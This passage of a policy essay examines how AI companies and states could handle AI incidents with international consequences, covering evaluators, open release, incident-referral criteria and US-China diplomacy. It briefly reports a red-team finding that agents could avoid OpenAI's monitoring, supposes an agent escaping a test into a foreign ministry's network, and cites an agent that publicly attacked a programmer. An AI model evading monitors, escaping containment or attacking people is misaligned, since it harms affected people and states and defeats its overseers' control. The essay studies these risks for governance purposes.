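The frameworks also measure severity by casualties and financial damage, which could miss an incident's geopolitical danger. OpenAI's 2025 document concentrates on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2026 one uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the missile that hit Przewodów killed two people, and the Hugging Face breach killed nobody. If a model under test broke into a rival's military network and damaged nothing, it would fall far below either threshold and could still be the most dangerous incident of the year. Companies could fix this with fairly little effort by asking in their risk assessments whom a foreign government would blame for a failure and what they could show that government.

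### Assessors inside the laboratories

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of how they applied their rules. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

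In an earlier test, two outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

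Anthropic compared its METR guests to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings, and it can't always publish everything. In a separate METR assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

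These organisations specialise in how AI models behave. They are well placed to discover that an agent could escape from a test, but probably not to judge how the Iranian government would react if it did. Adding somebody with experience of diplomatic crises would cost very little.

### Small firms

Small and medium-sized firms make up the largest share of Europe's AI industry, and they told SIPRI that they rarely prioritise dual use. A start-up that builds a chatbot on a large company's model gets some of that company's filters and monitoring, but one that runs a downloaded model or makes drones has to provide its own.

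Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. That makes sense for the risks of the most advanced models, which small firms can't afford to train, but less sense for drones. The developers of Betaflight, the free program that Ukrainian drone makers use, would fall below any threshold based on revenue or computing power.

### Review boards, partial publication and research partners

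University review boards usually advise on misuse only when researchers ask. In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein and colleagues describe a Stanford University programme that required researchers to discuss their project's risks to society with a panel before they could receive certain grants. The programme covered 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that it had influenced their project's design. This influence was self-reported, and few of the projects had much to do with war. Still, the panel reached people who would never have volunteered for a course, while they could still change their plans.

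Researchers can also publish only part of their work. The chemists whose model generated toxic molecules explained the general logic of the experiment but withheld the details. Others release a version with reduced capabilities, or release the work in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February and ending with the full one in November, by which time the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, so the staged release gave the world about six months to prepare instead of nine.

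Boulanin and colleagues also advise researchers to make sure their partners won't pass on sensitive parts of the work. This is hard because a partner may be trustworthy but work at an institute that reports to an army. Judging people by nationality would be easier for universities, but it would exclude many honest researchers and cut off the kind of contacts that the SIPRI–UN workshops tried to create by bringing together students from China, Iran and Europe.

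### The dispute over open release

The sharpest disagreement about publication is over open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model and run it on their own machines. Critics argue that this gives armed forces and attackers capabilities they could not easily build themselves. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open model, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. Days after the report, Meta announced it would let American defence agencies use Llama.

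Supporters of open release reply that restriction is also dangerous. Countries that feel shut out may retaliate through trade or look for other ways to make themselves feared. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American limits on exports of AI chips to China, to which China responded partly with a UN resolution criticising such controls. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 showed.

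Both sides can cite real cases, but the evidence of resentment comes from export controls, which governments impose. Nobody has shown that governments similarly resent a private company for keeping its model closed and selling access to it. The critics often overlook how little time a single company can gain by withholding a model. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and most of those open models come from China, where an American company's decision does not bind developers.

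The decision to release a model openly should therefore depend on what the release would add and whether the developer could reverse it. A company that hosts its own model can close an attacker's account and hand over records after an accident. It permanently gives up both options when it lets people download the model. That is a good reason to wait a few months before openly releasing a model with new hacking abilities, but not to withhold one that performs about as well as those already available.

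### When developers see the danger but can't stop it

All of these practices assume that a developer who foresees harm can do something about it. Critics of training doubt this, and the companies' documents partly support them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on risk reports, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on comparisons with its rivals. Anthropic's staff can report violations of its policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But an engineer worried about a foreign government's reaction might have no violation to report, because the policy has no rule about such reactions.

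Competition also limits what the leading companies do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now says it can't commit to its own recommendations for the industry unless others follow them. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but every company can make the same argument. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision dropped an earlier pledge not to release any model above "medium risk".

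Companies can still slow down when they have a strong enough reason. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its upcoming models for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. But these changes followed a public embarrassment, not a warning from staff. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the breach, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

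Governments can weaken a company's safeguards or punish the company for keeping them. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance argued in Paris that some companies' safeguards were partisan and harmed innovation, and Meta and YouTube relaxed some of their rules that year. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. The war with Iran began the next day, and the American targeting system Maven reportedly still used Claude.

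Maven also shows that employees can influence their company's work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

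On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company staff appealed directly to the US government by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking it to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They evidently believed that no company could do this alone. In September the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown, and the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments. The letter may have contributed, but so may the Hugging Face breach and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

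Resignations can draw attention to a danger, but they also remove the people most likely to notice the next one. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Yoshua Bengio then urged other safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If they all left, the companies would have more trouble recruiting, but the remaining staff would probably be less inclined to object.

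Supporters of training can reply that an institution can act only on what somebody in it notices. OpenAI's managers always had the power to monitor reinforcement learning runs, but they began doing so only after a breach and outside testing exposed the gap. Digital Watch Observatory's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) records a similar point from Michael Karimian of Microsoft, who said at a UN-hosted discussion that companies are in a unique position to identify risks early.

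The value of training depends on how often managers act on developers' warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice 30% of the dangers in their work, and training raises this to 60%. If managers act on one warning in ten, the share of dangers that the company deals with rises from 3% to 6%. If they act on half, it rises from 15% to 30%. The gain is five times as large in the second case, so it makes sense to train people where managers are likely to act on warnings, and to start with those who can approve or stop a release.

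The engineers who set up a hacking test can usually decide, without anyone's permission, how to isolate it, which records to keep and whom to call if the model escapes. If one of them had considered beforehand the consequences of the model reaching a foreign ministry's network, the team could have tightened the isolation or prepared a contact list in an afternoon. Such precautions don't require a company to give up a product or fall behind a rival, so competition is a weak excuse for skipping them.

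## Measures between states: incident reporting and crisis communication

When an AI system causes trouble abroad and its developer promptly calls its own government, an official still has to decide whether to tell the other state, find somebody there who will listen, and persuade that person that the incident was a mistake. Diplomats have spent decades working out procedures for this with ships, missiles and nuclear reactors, but have only begun to do so for AI.

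### Which incidents to report abroad

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. Its term for passing an incident on for such a response is "escalating", but "referring" is clearer because it avoids confusion with the escalation of a conflict. An assessor works through eight steps, then either refers the incident for joint action, alerts other countries, or discards the incident.

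| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The proposal excludes no field |
| 3 | Has an AI system given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody stolen a dangerous model? Is a developer unable to confirm that it can shut its system down? | If any answer is yes, refer at once |
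| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, add up the harm |
| 5 | Has any kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, refer |
| 6 | Has the harm reached two countries, or is it still spreading across borders? | Refer, or alert if the spreading harm is reversible and containing it needs no action abroad |
| 7 | Has the incident done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? | If so, refer |
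| 8 | Did severe harm nearly happen, and could the same fault affect other systems? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

The third step is the most useful because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. Most of the triggers in California's law and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, but a developer whose model has been stolen can see the theft and not what the thief does with the model. The World Health Organization's rules offer a precedent, since they require countries to report any case of smallpox, however mild.

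A Chinese state-sponsored group's espionage campaign using Claude, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, shows how the steps work. The answer at step 1 is yes, with high confidence, since Anthropic could see Claude doing most of the work. Step 2 excludes nothing. The answer at step 3 is no, because nobody had stolen the model or sought help with such a weapon, and Anthropic could still stop the attackers. Gomez and colleagues also answer no at step 4, which is debatable, since Anthropic had reported another Chinese group's misuse of Claude only a month earlier. At step 5 they rate the harm level 4 because the attackers had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries, so they refer the incident and stop there.

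A lower rating would not have changed the result, because harm in more than one country leads to a referral at step 6. But the whole assessment relies on Anthropic's own account, which outsiders could not verify.

### Where the criteria fall short

Gomez and colleagues tested the steps on ten incidents.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Refer | Severe harm |
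| Sexualised fake images made with Grok | Refer | Harm in at least 12 countries |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Refer | Harm across borders, including deaths |
| Russian military intelligence's influence campaign | Refer | Severe combined harm |
| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Refer | Severe harm |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
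| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its code | Alert | Could be severe on a larger scale |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli AI targeting in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada by a user whose chats OpenAI had flagged | Discard | AI did not cause it |

They discarded the Israeli case because it was military, although their own second step excludes no field and the case was, by their estimate, the most severe of the ten. They suggest passing such cases to another body, and they expect states to handle military incidents through defence channels anyway. That may be realistic, but it leaves out many of the incidents most likely to cause a war.

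The severity scale also worked badly for harm that is hard to count. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm to chatbot users level 3 in one place and level 4 in another. The influence campaign posed a different problem, because no developer's systems revealed it as a single operation. Intelligence agencies, journalists and people who audit the media uncovered it.

The most important omission for relations between states is intent. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 criteria and rejected intent because assessors can rarely establish it early. Leaving it out makes sense for an epidemic, which needs containing whether or not somebody started it deliberately. But a government that discovers a rival country's software in its networks mainly wants to know whether the rival put it there on purpose.

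Suppose an American company's agent escapes a test environment, enters a foreign ministry's network and reads some files before the company shuts it down. Because the company has regained control, the damage is slight and only one country is affected, an assessor would probably send an alert at most. Asking whether the incident affected another state's government, armed forces or critical infrastructure would catch such cases, and a developer could usually answer this within an hour.

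### Hotlines, advance notice and shared reports

A confidence-building measure is a step that makes states less likely to misread each other. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish such measures from traditional arms control, which relies on agreed limits and reductions. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project on confidence-building measures for AI in 2022. Its main report so far, *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), maps the risks and deliberately does not recommend measures. Puscas argues that governments first need a shared vocabulary, and shows how a technical fault in one state's system could lead another state to miscalculate.

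A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, suggested more specific measures: crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of what models can do, marks that identify AI-generated content, and joint exercises.

Hotlines are inexpensive, but they only help if states use them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Pakistani officials complained that India did not use its hotline after the stray missile incident of 2022.

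Advance notice works for missile launches because they are rare and easy to see. AI companies run too many tests to announce each one, and a rival would learn little from the list. Giving notice of trials of uncrewed ships or aircraft near a border would be more practical. Companies that test hacking agents could also register the servers they use with a neutral body, so that a victim could quickly find out whose agent it had caught. Criminals might try to pass off their attacks as registered tests, so the body would need to check the logs.

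Shared incident reports depend on people being willing to write them. The G7 countries' voluntary code of conduct for AI developers already recommends sharing information about incidents with governments and other companies. International aviation rules go further by having accident investigators look for causes without assigning blame, which makes pilots and airlines more willing to admit mistakes. An AI company facing lawsuits and a stock market listing would probably want similar protection.

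Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders, so a state gains little by hiding an accident. An escaped AI agent may leave no trace that points to its country of origin, so that country's government may be more tempted to keep quiet.

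### The incidents at sea agreement

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea is the model that writers on military AI cite most often. In the 1960s the two navies constantly followed and harassed each other, and an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in 1967. Under the agreement, each side promised to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other's ships, and to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. They also promised to give a few days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping, to exchange information about collisions through naval attachés, and to meet every year.

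Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, so the early decline can't be attributed to the agreement alone.

The agreement seems to have worked mainly because neither navy wanted to lose a ship and its crew by accident. It did not require either to give up ships or stop watching the other. Naval officers on both sides already knew what good seamanship looked like and could photograph a breach. They settled complaints among themselves, largely out of public view, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged almost all other relations between the two countries.

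Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement on autonomous systems in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such an agreement would suit uncrewed ships and aircraft, whose behaviour other crews can see. It would suit an agent inside a computer network less well, because the agent is much harder to watch, a private company probably runs it, and hackers have no shared rules of conduct like those sailors follow.

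The annual meetings would be easier to copy. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. The obstacle is that governments suspend meetings to punish each other. China and the United States have held talks on safety at sea since 1998, but China suspended them in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, at the time when a collision would have been most dangerous. The talks resumed in 2024.

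### Where diplomacy stands

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that left out military uses, and that December it adopted another on military AI. The Assembly's new scientific panel on AI covers only non-military subjects. Boulanin and colleagues complain that no single UN body therefore covers how civilian AI affects security, and that ministries separate civilian from military AI in the same way.

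Summits on responsible military AI have lost support. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at the first, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The United States and China have done more bilaterally. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of checking compliance and does not cover AI-generated advice to the people making that decision.

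In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

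The announcements were short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The American one covers "SI incidents" (SI, for Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for all AI), and the Chinese one covers "AI incidents". The difference may be harmless, but neither version defines an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel would be much more useful if it also carried logs and put the two sides' engineers in touch, so that each side could check the other's warnings.

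Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", which is a vague phrase. They did not resolve their dispute over AI chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

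Ten days earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. An American company could therefore have promised to warn France about an incident that the US government would rather discuss in private.

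On 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That deadline looked very optimistic four days after Trump's remarks in Shenzhen.

### Rules and training

Some advocates of binding rules would treat training as secondary. A legal duty to report incidents applies to careless companies as well as careful ones, while a course mostly reaches people willing to take it. Gomez and colleagues give another reason for compulsory reporting: developers are often the only ones who can see the early signs of an incident and have the least incentive to report it.

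Boulanin and colleagues accept much of this. They call responsible innovation a collective action problem, because every company would benefit if all were careful but each can gain by rushing. In their consultations, large companies preferred voluntary commitments and light national regulation, while academics and civil society groups pressed for enforceable rules. Boulanin and colleagues want both minimum standards and training. They point out that states could begin much of this work, including independent testing, without a treaty.

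A country can pass its own reporting law even when diplomatic deadlock blocks an international agreement. This weakens one argument for putting training first.

Reporting rules still work only if somebody notices that they apply. In an invented example, a company detects 60% of the occasions when its AI agents enter a foreign network, its engineers recognise half of those as a matter for governments, managers report half of what the engineers raise, and officials pass on 80% of the reports. The foreign government then learns of 12% of the incidents. Training that raised recognition to 90% would increase that share to about 22%, while a law that instead raised managers' reporting to 95% would increase it to about 23%. Both together would increase it to about 41%.

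The training in this example could be very short. Engineers would only need to know that they must report any unauthorised entry into a foreign network, however little damage it does, and whom to call. Officials also need practice, because a cyber security agency that treats the report as a routine technical matter may not think to tell the foreign ministry, and the other state would then have to guess what had happened.
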